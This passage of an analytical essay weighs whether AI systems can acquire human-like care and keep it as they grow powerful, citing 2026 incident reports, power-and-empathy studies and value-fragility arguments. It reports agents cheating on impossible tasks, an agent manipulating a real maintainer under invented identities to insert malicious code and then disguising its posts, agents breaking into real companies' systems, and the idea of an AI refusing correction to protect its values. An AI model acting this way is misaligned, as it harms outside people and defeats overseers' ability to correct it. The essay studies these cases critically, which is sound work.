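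METR acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on summaries by copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made up about 5% of the attackers. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was analysing, and METR worries that its summaries may be too charitable. The investigators didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail. The 700 attackers also don't represent all the agents in the test, since those that found the message board had often received impossible tasks. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, so the attack wasn't the work of a few unusual copies.

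### Deceiving a stranger

Later in July, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them access to the real internet and turned off the filters that developers use to block misuse. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs.

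Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs, but that isn't strong evidence that they never would. If each run had a 5% chance of such an action, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing none in 44 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained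 and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

AISI concludes that the agent did all this to solve the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, and impossible tasks may well encourage cheating. But in other runs the agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told it not to manipulate people, because AISI hadn't thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

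This case is more relevant to the empathy objection than the Hugging Face attack is. A decent person in the agent's position would have had a reason to stop as soon as success depended on deceiving a stranger. An AI with an action-based motivation against lying would have stopped at that point, however much it wanted to solve the challenge. The agent may not have thought the maintainer was real. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions had effects outside the test, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

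### Three companies and three responses

The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

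| Model | Runs | What it concluded about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | That the company was real, though in two runs it decided that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | That the internet might be real, then that it was simulated | Continued |
| An internal research model | 1 | That the company was real | Stopped |

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate makes the models look better than they were, because in most runs Claude presumably never reached a real company's system and so never had to decide what to do about one. The five runs where a model clearly recognised that it was attacking a real system are more informative, and the model stopped in only one of them.

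Mythos 5 never settled on the view that its target was real. Early on, it correctly reasoned that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then convinced itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. The relevant moral rule evidently had some weight in the model's reasoning. But the rule stopped protecting people once the model believed they weren't real, which it had a strong incentive to believe.

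Anthropic says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It is somewhat encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped, but warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison. That caution is justified, since the newest model had only one run and had already broken into the company before it stopped. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the incidents being seen as operational failures.

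In a later assessment, Anthropic was less comfortable and couldn't identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had become less common in its released models over time, and suggested that better training was the reason. But it admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking challenge with no legitimate solution.

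### What were the misbehaving AIs after?

Before any of these incidents, Carlsmith reviewed cases of AI misbehaviour and found that the AIs had mostly deceived people or resisted shutdown in pursuit of goals that people can easily understand. Some were trying to be helpful or harmless, as they interpreted those words. Others had shifted into a different persona or just wanted to complete the task. He allowed that a few may have come to want power or survival for its own sake. He hadn't seen an especially worrying case in which an AI turned on people in pursuit of something truly strange, but he warned that this could change fast.

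The incidents of 2026 largely support him. The agents in all three investigations were trying to pass a test. The Hugging Face case is slightly different, because many of the agents were confident that the task was impossible and were looking for a way to appear to have done it. OpenAI had wanted agents that could find and use a flaw, but some of the agents it got were aiming for a passing score, as students often do.

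This pattern is some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to fill an AI with strange preferences. The Hugging Face agents had internet access and stolen credentials for days. If many of them had also cared strongly about something unrelated to the test, it might have shown up in their reasoning, but METR's list of motives contains little that could be a sign of it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because an AI that had learned to value high scores and many other things would also concentrate on the score during a test, especially if its time was limited. Carlsmith suspects that current AIs have strange motives and finds some of their recorded reasoning creepy.

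Understandable goals can also lead to harm, as when someone robs a bank for money. The agents were dangerous because they gave too little weight to the people in their way, and a stranger goal than a test score would have made no difference to Hugging Face.

### Counting the good behaviour

Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often treat bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier. He finds it notable that fairly basic training has produced models that usually behave well even in situations unlike those in training.

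Good and bad behaviour are both evidence about a model's values, but they needn't count equally. Suppose that a model with robust values would misbehave in 1% of difficult situations and a model with fragile values in 20%. One case of misbehaviour then multiplies the odds that the values are fragile by 20, while one case of good behaviour multiplies them by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. It therefore takes about 14 good cases to offset each bad one. On these invented figures, Mythos 5 would need about 126 good runs to offset its nine bad ones in AISI's test, and it had 34. The true balance is less lopsided because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

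Ordinary conversations add much less evidence of either kind. A model would help someone with a tax form whether its values were robust or fragile, so millions of such conversations provide little evidence of how it would behave when cheating would benefit it. The most useful examples of good behavior are those in which a model gave something up, such as the internal Claude model that abandoned its attack and the agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

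Developers can also correct bad behaviour once they find it. In an August 2026 study, Anthropic asked Claude to work as an automated researcher and improve the training of other models. Claude worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its rules. It found ways to reduce all ten without making the models less capable. The methods also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had practised on.

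Anthropic measures success by how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score a method closes. The most striking result was for deception, where Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for methods that human researchers had proposed. For example, if a model had originally deceived people in 40% of test cases, closing 85% of the gap would reduce that to 6%, while closing 20% would reduce it to 32%.

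This suggests that bad behaviour isn't a fixed feature of language models, and that developers may be able to remove a good deal of it quickly. But the study started with problems that researchers had already identified and could test for. Anthropic's release checks missed the behaviour that led to the three break-ins, and developers can't train a model against a fault they haven't noticed. The methods might also make a model more honest in general, or they might only make it deceive less in situations that resemble the tests. The results from hidden tests and larger models make the second possibility less likely, but don't rule it out.

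Researchers have also studied models' internal workings. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts, and explored what these might mean for its behaviour. Anthropic's shorter account, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that internal machinery imitating human psychology could help a model play its human-like character.

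An optimist about AI empathy would want to find emotion concepts in a model, because a model with no concept of distress could hardly be moved by it. But a good con artist also needs that concept, and the sober actress in Yudkowsky and Soares's example has a very accurate concept of drunkenness. The important question is how these representations affect the model's behavior. A representation of sympathy might make it gentler with a frightened user, while one of desperation might make it readier to cheat at an impossible task. Evidence that representations of sympathy can keep a model from harming someone when it would gain by doing so would support the empathy objection much more than evidence that the concepts exist.

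### When the model thinks it is a test

Researchers usually worry that a model will recognise a test of its character and behave better than it otherwise would, which would make it look safer than it is. The incidents of 2026 show that a model can also behave worse when it thinks nothing around it is real, which is why Mythos 5 did real damage. Someone who shoots hundreds of people in a video game isn't a murderer, but they would be very dangerous if the game could fire real guns without their noticing.

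This makes it hard to infer a model's values from any staged scenario, including the blackmail test. A model might blackmail a supervisor it takes for a character in a story and still treat real supervisors well, or it might refuse only because it recognised what the researchers were looking for. Real incidents only partly avoid this problem, because all the agents in these three cases began with an exercise that told them to break into something. They were also running without some of the safeguards that companies use for the public, although the Claude models in Anthropic's three incidents had been through their normal safety training. Their rates of misbehaviour are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would harm someone while answering a customer's emails.

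Humans could also stop most of these agents. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out of its systems. Nobody has yet tested a superintelligence, or any AI that could expect to win a conflict with humanity, so there is no example of how a model behaves when only its own restraint protects people.

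## Would human-like values survive the step from a capable person to a superintelligence?

Suppose training did give an AI roughly the care for others that a decent person has. The chemist with the rich uncle is such a person, but she has only been a clever human among other humans. A superintelligence with the same feelings would have no equals and wouldn't need anyone's help. It would have options no human has faced, and it could change itself and run many copies of itself.

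### How the position differs

The chemist has a sister who would tell her if she was becoming cruel, and she knows that the police investigate suspicious deaths. A superintelligence might have nobody who could stop or shame it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes argues both sides of this problem, as a pessimist and as an optimist. The pessimist says that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody could detect, so it would have no such scene to imagine. The optimist answers that Byrnes dreads being caught even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, yet hardly hesitates to publicly contradict people who will think less of him for it. He therefore seems to care more about being honest than about being liked. People also try to live up to what a cartoon character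 would think of them, though the character could never catch them.

Byrnes concludes that pride in one's own virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right kind of setup. His evidence is thin because it comes from one scrupulous man who has spent his life among equals. His pessimist also suspects that people keep this pride only if they occasionally deal with others who might really find them out. If so, an AI that answered to nobody could gradually lose the virtue.

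Not needing people's help could make an AI more likely to harm them in some ways and less likely in others. The chemist depends on farmers, electricians and nurses, so she has selfish reasons as well as kind ones to stay on good terms with people. An AI that ran its own factories would have only the kind ones. But people also hurt one another because they are poor or afraid, and a secure AI that needed nothing from people would have fewer such reasons to hurt them.

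New options are a problem because human moral feelings developed around familiar choices. The chemist has never had to decide whether to edit every human brain so that nobody would be violent again. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share several stations and then split. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, and a devout believer agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. In Alexander's caricature of the extremes, the utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer has everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone. Someone who faces only familiar choices can behave well all her life without finding out what her values would lead her to do in unfamiliar ones, which a superintelligence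 could soon face.

Copying an AI removes a protection that human groups have because their members differ. Suppose a thousand people join a criminal plot and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 99.996%. If a thousand copies of one AI all reason identically, either all of them report the plot or none does, so the chance of any report is 1%. Real copies fall somewhere between these two cases because they see different things. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent refused to take part, but none alerted a human. Copying also makes the outcome depend on the character of the original. If the original is good, this is an advantage, since the copies won't include the few murderers found in any large human population.

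The chemist also can't delete her sense of guilt, however inconvenient it becomes. An AI might be able to delete its own, or build a successor without one. Whether it would want to depends on what it already values.

### Experiments on power and empathy

If power reliably made people less empathetic, that would be a bad sign for a mind modelled on them. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported such an effect in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006). In one experiment, 42 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. They then imagined that a colleague had a bad dinner at a restaurant recommended by a friend, and emailed the friend to say it was "marvelous, just marvelous." The students knew the colleague was being sarcastic, but the friend had no way to know. Those who had written about having power were more likely to assume the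 friend would notice the sarcasm. The groups differed by 0.77 standard deviations, a large effect in psychology.

The effect disappeared in a much larger repetition by Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), *Many Labs 3*, which gave the same task to 2,969 people, mostly students at 20 sites. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. In another of Galinsky's experiments, people who felt powerful were more likely to draw a letter E on their foreheads so that it read correctly from their own point of view instead of an onlooker's. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, got mixed results when they repeated it, and their overall estimate was compatible with an effect in either direction.

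These experiments concern understanding another person's viewpoint, but the question about AI is mainly whether it would go on caring about people. In *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, Gerben van Kleef and colleagues had pairs of students tell each other about painful experiences. Students with a stronger sense of power felt less distress and less compassion. But as the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Power and Compassion Mutually Exclusive?* explains, the researchers measured the students' sense of power with a questionnaire rather than giving anyone power. The link may therefore exist because colder people tend to feel more powerful.

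Guo and Yun (2026), in *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, randomly assigned 146 students to recall either having power or being under someone else's. Those who recalled having power rated their empathy at 4.14 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.33 for the others, a difference of 1.45 standard deviations. That is suspiciously large, because the same exercise changed how powerful the students felt by only 0.55 standard deviations. The study also had no neutral group, so recalling powerlessness may have raised empathy without the memory of power lowering it. FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a 2025 attempt to repeat a different study of empathic concern. It found no significant difference between 136 people in a powerful condition and 129 in a powerless one. Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall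 (2009), in *Give a Person Power and He or She Will Show Interpersonal Sensitivity*, argued that power has the opposite effect and makes people more sensitive to others, though their samples were also small.

The confusion may arise partly because remembering power is a poor substitute for having it. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports two preregistered studies in which the usual exercises didn't significantly change how powerful people felt, so the failed replications don't show that real power is harmless.

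*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* describes a more realistic test, in which leaders controlled real money and could either benefit the whole group or take more for themselves and reduce the group's total. Among 478 participants, leaders behaved more corruptly when they had more followers and when they had more freedom to choose. In a second study of 240 people, those who scored higher for honesty behaved better at first, but power still corrupted them. This is the most troubling result for anyone who hopes to predict how an AI will behave with great power from how it behaves with little.

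The money game doesn't show whether power changed what people wanted or only allowed them to act on it. This makes no difference to the people who lose their money, but it matters to AI developers, who might be able to find a hidden motive before the AI becomes powerful but couldn't find one that doesn't exist until the AI has power.

The results may also depend on human biology. In the second study, corruption was highest among powerful leaders who also had high testosterone, which an AI doesn't have. But a language model might learn from human writing how powerful characters behave, and act the same way when it has power.

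Accountability may help. *Acceleration with steering* reports experiments in which people treated others more fairly when they had power and either took another person's perspective or had to answer for their decisions. A superintelligence could take our perspective whenever it liked, but it might never have to answer to us.

### Rulers without checks

Absolute rulers have had far more power than any participant in an experiment, and many used it terribly. Stalin had hundreds of thousands of people shot in 1937 and 1938 alone. Byrnes's optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. Lee led Singapore for about 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The example is weaker than it sounds, because Lee's government imprisoned opponents without trial and Byrnes himself says that Lee's power wasn't absolute.

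Rulers are also an unusual sample. Most dictators wanted power badly enough to fight for it, so their cruelty may be as much a cause of their position as a result of it. A developer could choose an AI that had never sought power. Dictators also fear their generals, and Stalin killed many people because he thought they might overthrow him. A superintelligence with no rivals wouldn't have that reason to kill, but it also might not need living soldiers and farmers, as Stalin did.

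The record undermines the assumption that human values are enough. Carlsmith points out that nobody would consider a typical person safe to put in permanent charge of the galaxies with no way for others to intervene. He calls this "a very high standard" and thinks a great many humans would do much better than an AI that only wanted paperclips. So an AI as good as an ordinary person might spare humanity but still rule badly.

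### Ordinary people and farmed animals

Farming is a better guide to how ordinarily kind people treat the powerless. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens. Few of the people who eat them are cruel. Many would be upset to watch someone hurt a hen, and would spend a month's wages on an operation for their dog. They eat chicken because it is cheap and tastes good, and because somebody else does the killing out of sight.

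Byrnes's account of empathy helps explain this. He thinks people are constantly deciding, mostly without noticing, whether to empathise or to shut others out, and that the decision depends partly on which feels better. For example, people may avoid thinking about the hen because it would spoil their dinner. People can also start to empathise, as when someone who regarded bees as little machines comes to care about them because her friends do. Byrnes remarks that people by and large want animals to be treated well "when it's costless". If an AI cared about people only that much, even a small benefit to it could outweigh our interests.

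But the AI in this case is assumed to care about people directly, whereas human sympathy developed among humans and extends only weakly to chickens. How people treat babies might therefore be a fairer comparison than how they treat chickens. Babies are as helpless as hens and usually fare much better, but they are also members of our own species, and we were all babies once. An AI that learned its concern from human writing might treat people as its own kind or as another kind, and its intelligence doesn't determine which.

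Another difference is that farmers keep animals alive because they are useful, while a superintelligence might have no use for people. The United States had more than 20 million horses before tractors and cars replaced them, and only about three million by 1960. Many people loved horses, but their affection didn't sustain most of the horse population once the work was gone. Some people still kept horses for pleasure, so some care can outlast usefulness, but the owners decided how many to keep.

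### Old desires and new means

An agent can act against the purpose that shaped it without changing any of its desires. The usual example is contraception. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex and tenderness towards children instead of a direct wish to spread their genes. For most of history, people who followed these desires had many children. Modern contraception let people have sex without pregnancy, and the average number of births per woman worldwide has fallen from about five in the 1960s to a little over two. Lower child mortality and more education for girls, among other things, also contributed. Still, a species that wanted above all to spread its genes would have responded to safer childhoods and better medicine by having more children.

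Something similar could happen to an AI that enjoyed the company of contented people. While real people were the only company available, it would have a reason to make them contented. Once it could build artificial companions who were always contented, it might lose interest in us, even though its values had not changed.

The example has limits as a forecast because natural selection involves no foresight or advance testing of how people would respond to the pill. Developers can think ahead and test how an AI responds to imaginary versions of new technologies. They can also aim at kindness directly, as Carlsmith noted. But they can only test for inventions they think of, and a superintelligence would be better at inventing than they are.

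### What reflection does to values

An AI might also change its values by thinking about them. Carlsmith quotes Soares's prediction that the first artificial minds will be a mess of badly connected parts, and that their eventual behaviour will depend on how they resolve the tensions between those parts. For example, an AI might care about people and also like order. Because people are disorderly, it may decide that it had really valued people living peacefully on a schedule all along. The facts would equally allow it to decide that order mattered only because it helped people do as they pleased.

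Yudkowsky thinks values are harder to get right than beliefs. When a mind has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail and it has a chance to notice. But no failed prediction alerts a mind that has behaved well in every test so far and then settles on a terrible goal. Many different sets of values are internally consistent, and he expects an AI that reflects on its values to end up with a set that people would hate.

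Carlsmith asks why the same argument wouldn't condemn humans, whose minds are also a mess of parts. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, are very similar to negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, and the two groups often think in the same style and read the same blogs. Yet when each group follows its theory to the end, one seeks a universe full of bliss and the other seeks an empty universe. People might converge if they all reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that so far lacks a defence. His comparison is no reassurance about AI, because it shows that giving an AI human values and plenty of time to think wouldn't settle which goals it ends up with.

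The widening of moral concern is the best example of values changing for the better. Slavery was legal in most of the world for most of recorded history, and no government now defends it. Learning facts can produce some progress of this kind. On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of leaded petrol. Politicians who disagreed about how much governments should regulate business could agree to act once they knew that lead was damaging children's brains. A superintelligence would know far more than any politician, so if it cared about children, it would be much better at protecting them.

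But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that knowledge would resolve every moral disagreement, or that moral concern inevitably widens. They suggest that the idea of equal souls spread partly because Christians who held it felt obliged to convert foreigners. They also say that nobody yet knows whether a society can go on valuing everyone equally for a century or two without a religion that teaches it. Christianity can't be the whole explanation, since many slave owners were Christians too. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom, most successfully in Haiti, and former slaves wrote books that changed their readers' minds, neither of which chickens can do. People could argue with a superintelligence, but they couldn't force it to listen, so they would be heard only if it wanted to hear them.

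Values can drift even without reflection. Byrnes's pessimist imagines an AI that obeys society's norms but also wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible. It might gradually and unintentionally change the norms until they permitted what they had once forbidden. His optimist replies that human culture drifts because nobody controls it, whereas a single powerful AI could notice the drift and object. Byrnes now thinks the danger is real but avoidable.

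### Protecting good values and bad ones

Bostrom argues that agents usually have reason to keep their goals. This tendency was described earlier as a danger, but it also offers some protection against drift. A mother offered a pill that would make her indifferent to her baby would refuse it, even though she would sleep better, because she can foresee what would happen to the baby. An AI that cared about people in the same way would have a reason to preserve that care and to check every redesign for damage to it.

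Hinton's comparison with a mother depends on human-like values surviving this step. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), he told a festival in Tenerife in October 2026 that developers should consider building AIs that would stay committed to human wellbeing even if they could modify their own programming.

An AI with flawed values would protect them for the same reason. Suppose it had learned to care only about people who had talked to it. If its developers tried to extend its concern to everyone else, it could foresee that it would spend less effort on the people it already cared about. It would refuse the change as firmly as the mother refuses the pill, and it might feel just as loving.

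| | The AI can protect its values | The AI can't protect its values |
|---|---|---|
| Its care is sound | The care lasts | The care may drift, or people may damage it |
| Its care has a flaw | The flaw lasts | People may find the flaw and correct it |

Goal preservation therefore makes it more important to get an AI's values right before the AI can defend them. A sound AI might also want people to check it, as a good surgeon asks a colleague to look at a difficult scan. That would help with mistakes it could recognise. But if it were sure a correction was wrong, its care for people would give it a reason to refuse, and its only reason to agree would be a separate willingness to accept correction.

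Even an AI that wants to preserve its values might be unable to control what a much cleverer successor wants, as in Salib's objection to self-improvement.

### How far present behaviour supports a forecast

Optimists can argue that superintelligence will probably arrive in steps, with each new AI somewhat more capable than the last, so developers can test each one and fix the problems they find. An AI that already cares about people will help keep its successors kind, and it will get better at this as it learns more. It will also lack the fear, poverty and hormones that may explain much of what powerful humans do. On this view, a long record of good behaviour at each level of capability is reasonable evidence of how AIs at the next level will behave.

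The pessimist replies that people could have stopped every AI in that record. At some point an AI becomes able to win a conflict with humanity, and it may gain many new options at about the time its developers lose the ability to correct it.

A made-up calculation illustrates the source of the disagreement. Suppose there are ten steps from present systems to superintelligence, and each has a 5% chance of breaking the AI's care for people.

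| Assumption | Chance that care survives all ten steps |
|---|---|
| Developers never repair a failure | 60% |
| They repair four in five failures after every step | 90% |
| They do so after the first nine steps but can't after the tenth | 87% |
| The same, but the tenth step has a 50% chance of breaking the AI's care | 46% |

Repairs matter a great deal, which supports the optimist's case. But the last two rows differ only because of the tenth step, and success at the first nine is little evidence of success at the tenth if that step is unlike the others. Present behaviour is fairly good evidence of how a slightly stronger AI would act under similar supervision, but much weaker evidence of how a superintelligence would act when nobody can stop it.

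Even Byrnes, who is trying to design human-like care, isn't confident that it would last. He presents a pessimistic view, in which his scheme is so convoluted that it is hard to believe it would stay stable under unprecedented power, new technology and self-modification. He also presents an optimistic view, in which the complexity hints that there may be a simpler design nobody has found yet.

Developers could also try to make the final step smaller by having several AIs of similar strength monitor one another, while people kept, for as long as possible, the ability to shut down any of them. An AI with superhuman abilities would then still be accountable to others as capable as itself. The AIs would need to differ enough in their values and training that they didn't all fail together, so copies of the same model wouldn't be enough.

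## How close to human values must an AI come for people to survive?

Developers are unlikely to get an AI's values exactly right, so people's prospects depend on how large an error they could survive. Value fragility is the claim that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values would produce a future nearly worthless by human standards. But people could still be alive in such a future. If an AI left Earth alone and turned the rest of the galaxy into paperclips, people could survive on Earth but would lose almost everything they might have done with the galaxy.

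### Leaving out one value

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, predicted that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". In one of his examples, a mind that has almost every human value but doesn't mind boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind values the feelings people enjoy, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. A third values everything people do except conscious experience, so it goes on making real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky wasn't sure the third was possible, because consciousness still confused him. He claimed that there is more than one value whose loss alone would leave the future almost worthless, but not that this is true of every value.

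Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence might see nothing pointless in endless repetition, because an efficient agent explores only as long as it expects to find something better. Someone who wanted only the best soup in town would try a number of restaurants and then eat at the same one for the rest of their life. People want novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of evolution that most possible minds wouldn't share. He says he would welcome a future full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thinks it will come about only if something that values it works to create it.

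These examples describe what might go wrong without showing that it usually would. The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen is called extremal Goodhart. It holds that two goals can agree on familiar options but conflict among the far larger number that a superintelligence could consider. In a forest, for instance, sweeter fruit tends to be riper and more nourishing, but a chemist who could make anything and wanted only sweetness would end up with an artificial sweetener that contains no nourishment. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the two goals diverge.

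### Two goods and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a result of this kind for a simple model. A person wants more of several features of the world, but resources are too limited for all of them to increase forever. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these features, and the robot keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

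If the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to improve a feature that is in the objective, so the state wouldn't be final.

Suppose a colony has 100 units of labour to divide between food and shelter. People need both, so we can measure how well off they are by multiplying the two amounts and taking the square root. The colony starts with 10 units of food and 90 of shelter, and somebody tells an AI to produce as much food as possible.

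| Food | Shelter | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The AI's score rises with every row. People are better off at first, but the AI continues past the best mixture until they have plenty of food and nowhere to live. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a less deadly example in which a website's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their system optimises only the first two. Total value rises, levels off and then falls below where it started, and this happens whichever two features the designers choose.

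The final state isn't always terrible. If people found shelter pleasant but could manage without it, having none might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore give two conditions under which the robot will eventually push total value below any given level. The first is, roughly, that a world changed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough to make the whole situation bad.

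They also prove that the damage can be avoided. If the AI must leave unchanged every feature its objective omits, then with a suitable objective, a higher score always makes people better off. That is hard in practice, because the AI would have to protect things its designers hadn't thought to mention. People could instead revise the objective as they saw the results. In the colony, they would tell the AI to stop at 50 units of food. Revising the objective is certain to help only if the AI doesn't waste resources, acts slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere when they make changes.

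Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite this work as an argument for catastrophic risk that doesn't rely on instrumental convergence. The robot does its damage without seeking power over anyone. But the damage becomes permanent only if people can't correct the objective, so an AI's reason to preserve its goals still matters a great deal. A superintelligence might also finish rearranging the colony before anyone noticed the houses disappearing.

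### Getting a value slightly wrong

The robot gives the omitted features no weight at all. AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks an AI that learned from a lot of human data is unlikely to make this kind of mistake. She points out that one could call human faces fragile too, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but programs trained on photographs almost never do. Similarly, a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, while a system that learned values from examples would probably include it but get its importance slightly wrong.

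Suppose people in the colony give food and shelter equal weight, while an AI cares about both but gives shelter less than half the total weight. If its values otherwise have the same form as theirs, it divides the labour between food and shelter in proportion to the weight it gives each.

| Share of weight the AI gives shelter | Value to people, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
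| 40% | 98% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0% | 0% |

A moderate error in an AI's values does people little harm, and even a weight of 1% is very different from zero. A superintelligence might also make far more of everything. If it had the equivalent of 100,000 units of labour instead of 100, the 1% it devoted to shelter would be 1,000 units. People would be about 200 times better off than with the best possible use of the original 100 units, though they would still get only a fifth of what they could have had.

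However, the example assumes that the AI's concept of shelter matches people's. If it had learned to count anything that keeps off the rain, it might give shelter the right weight and still put everyone in a steel box. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes recognising cats in unusual photographs from producing the most cat-like image possible. An AI probably needs a more accurate concept of a cat for the second task, because it is searching for whatever satisfies the concept best. Programs that generate ordinary faces are therefore only limited evidence about an AI that would maximise what it values. Carlsmith notes that current AIs give quite reasonable results when asked for the most cat-like image, but he isn't sure that this is the right test. Searching for the image that a classifier scores most highly as a cat might produce something very different.

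Grace finds it hard to describe a value system close enough to ours for an AI to learn it by mistake, yet bad enough to be a disaster. One possibility she considers is an AI that takes people's inaction as a sign that they like things as they are, and suppresses every attempt to improve them. She accepts that an AI might instead pretend to share human values, in which case its real ones could be almost anything. If developers can prevent that, she thinks the remaining error may well be small, but she says it is unknown how small it would have to be for people to survive.

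Yudkowsky now puts less emphasis on near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains that his book with Soares doesn't rely heavily on value fragility because current techniques are too poor to produce "that kind of close miss". He expects an AI whose values look roughly right in training but are best satisfied by something quite different outside it, rather than one that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not music. So he and Grace disagree more about whether the error would be small than about whether a small error would be fatal.

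### Would fragility condemn other people too?

People already disagree about what is valuable, usually without catastrophe. Grace concludes that human values occupy a region rather than a single point. She sees no reason to expect an AI with values inside that region to create a worse future than other humans would. A larger region includes values that aren't especially human but whose holders would behave acceptably under the right incentives, as many selfish people do. She expects this second region to be smaller for very capable AIs. That is a serious limitation, since people with different values live together partly because none of them can impose their own on everyone else.

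Carlsmith asks what value fragility would imply if a person had the power to shape the future. Some of his friends would be happy with two of the futures that Yudkowsky gave as examples of lost value, one of endlessly repeated bliss and one in which people live inside machines that give them wonderful experiences. If the friends would still want these futures after long reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards they are as dangerous as a paperclip maximiser. Selfish people are worse still by those standards, since they each want good things for themselves.

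The argument also applies to your future self. Your values might change slightly if you read a book or fell in love, so a strict believer in fragility could trust only the person they are at this moment. Carlsmith emphasises that Yudkowsky doesn't hold this view. Carlsmith presents it as a reason to doubt that the premises are right as stated, or to look for some fact about humans that exempts them.

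The economist Robin Hanson makes the same point about future generations. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he summarises one of Yudkowsky and Soares's core claims as being that knowing evolution or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. Evolution produced human minds, and our descendants will live in very different circumstances. As Carlsmith reports, Hanson asks whether future humans' values will also be too different from ours by default.

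A defender can answer that humans share bodies, genes and upbringings that AIs lack. Carlsmith agrees that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another, but he thinks it's unclear whether the characters today's AIs play are that far outside the human range. He also identifies values that largely avoid this problem. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering can be satisfied with many futures without it. Someone who cares at least a little about how things go by other people's standards will leave room for what those people want, even if their own tastes are peculiar. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the worry that this kind of niceness is also hard to produce.

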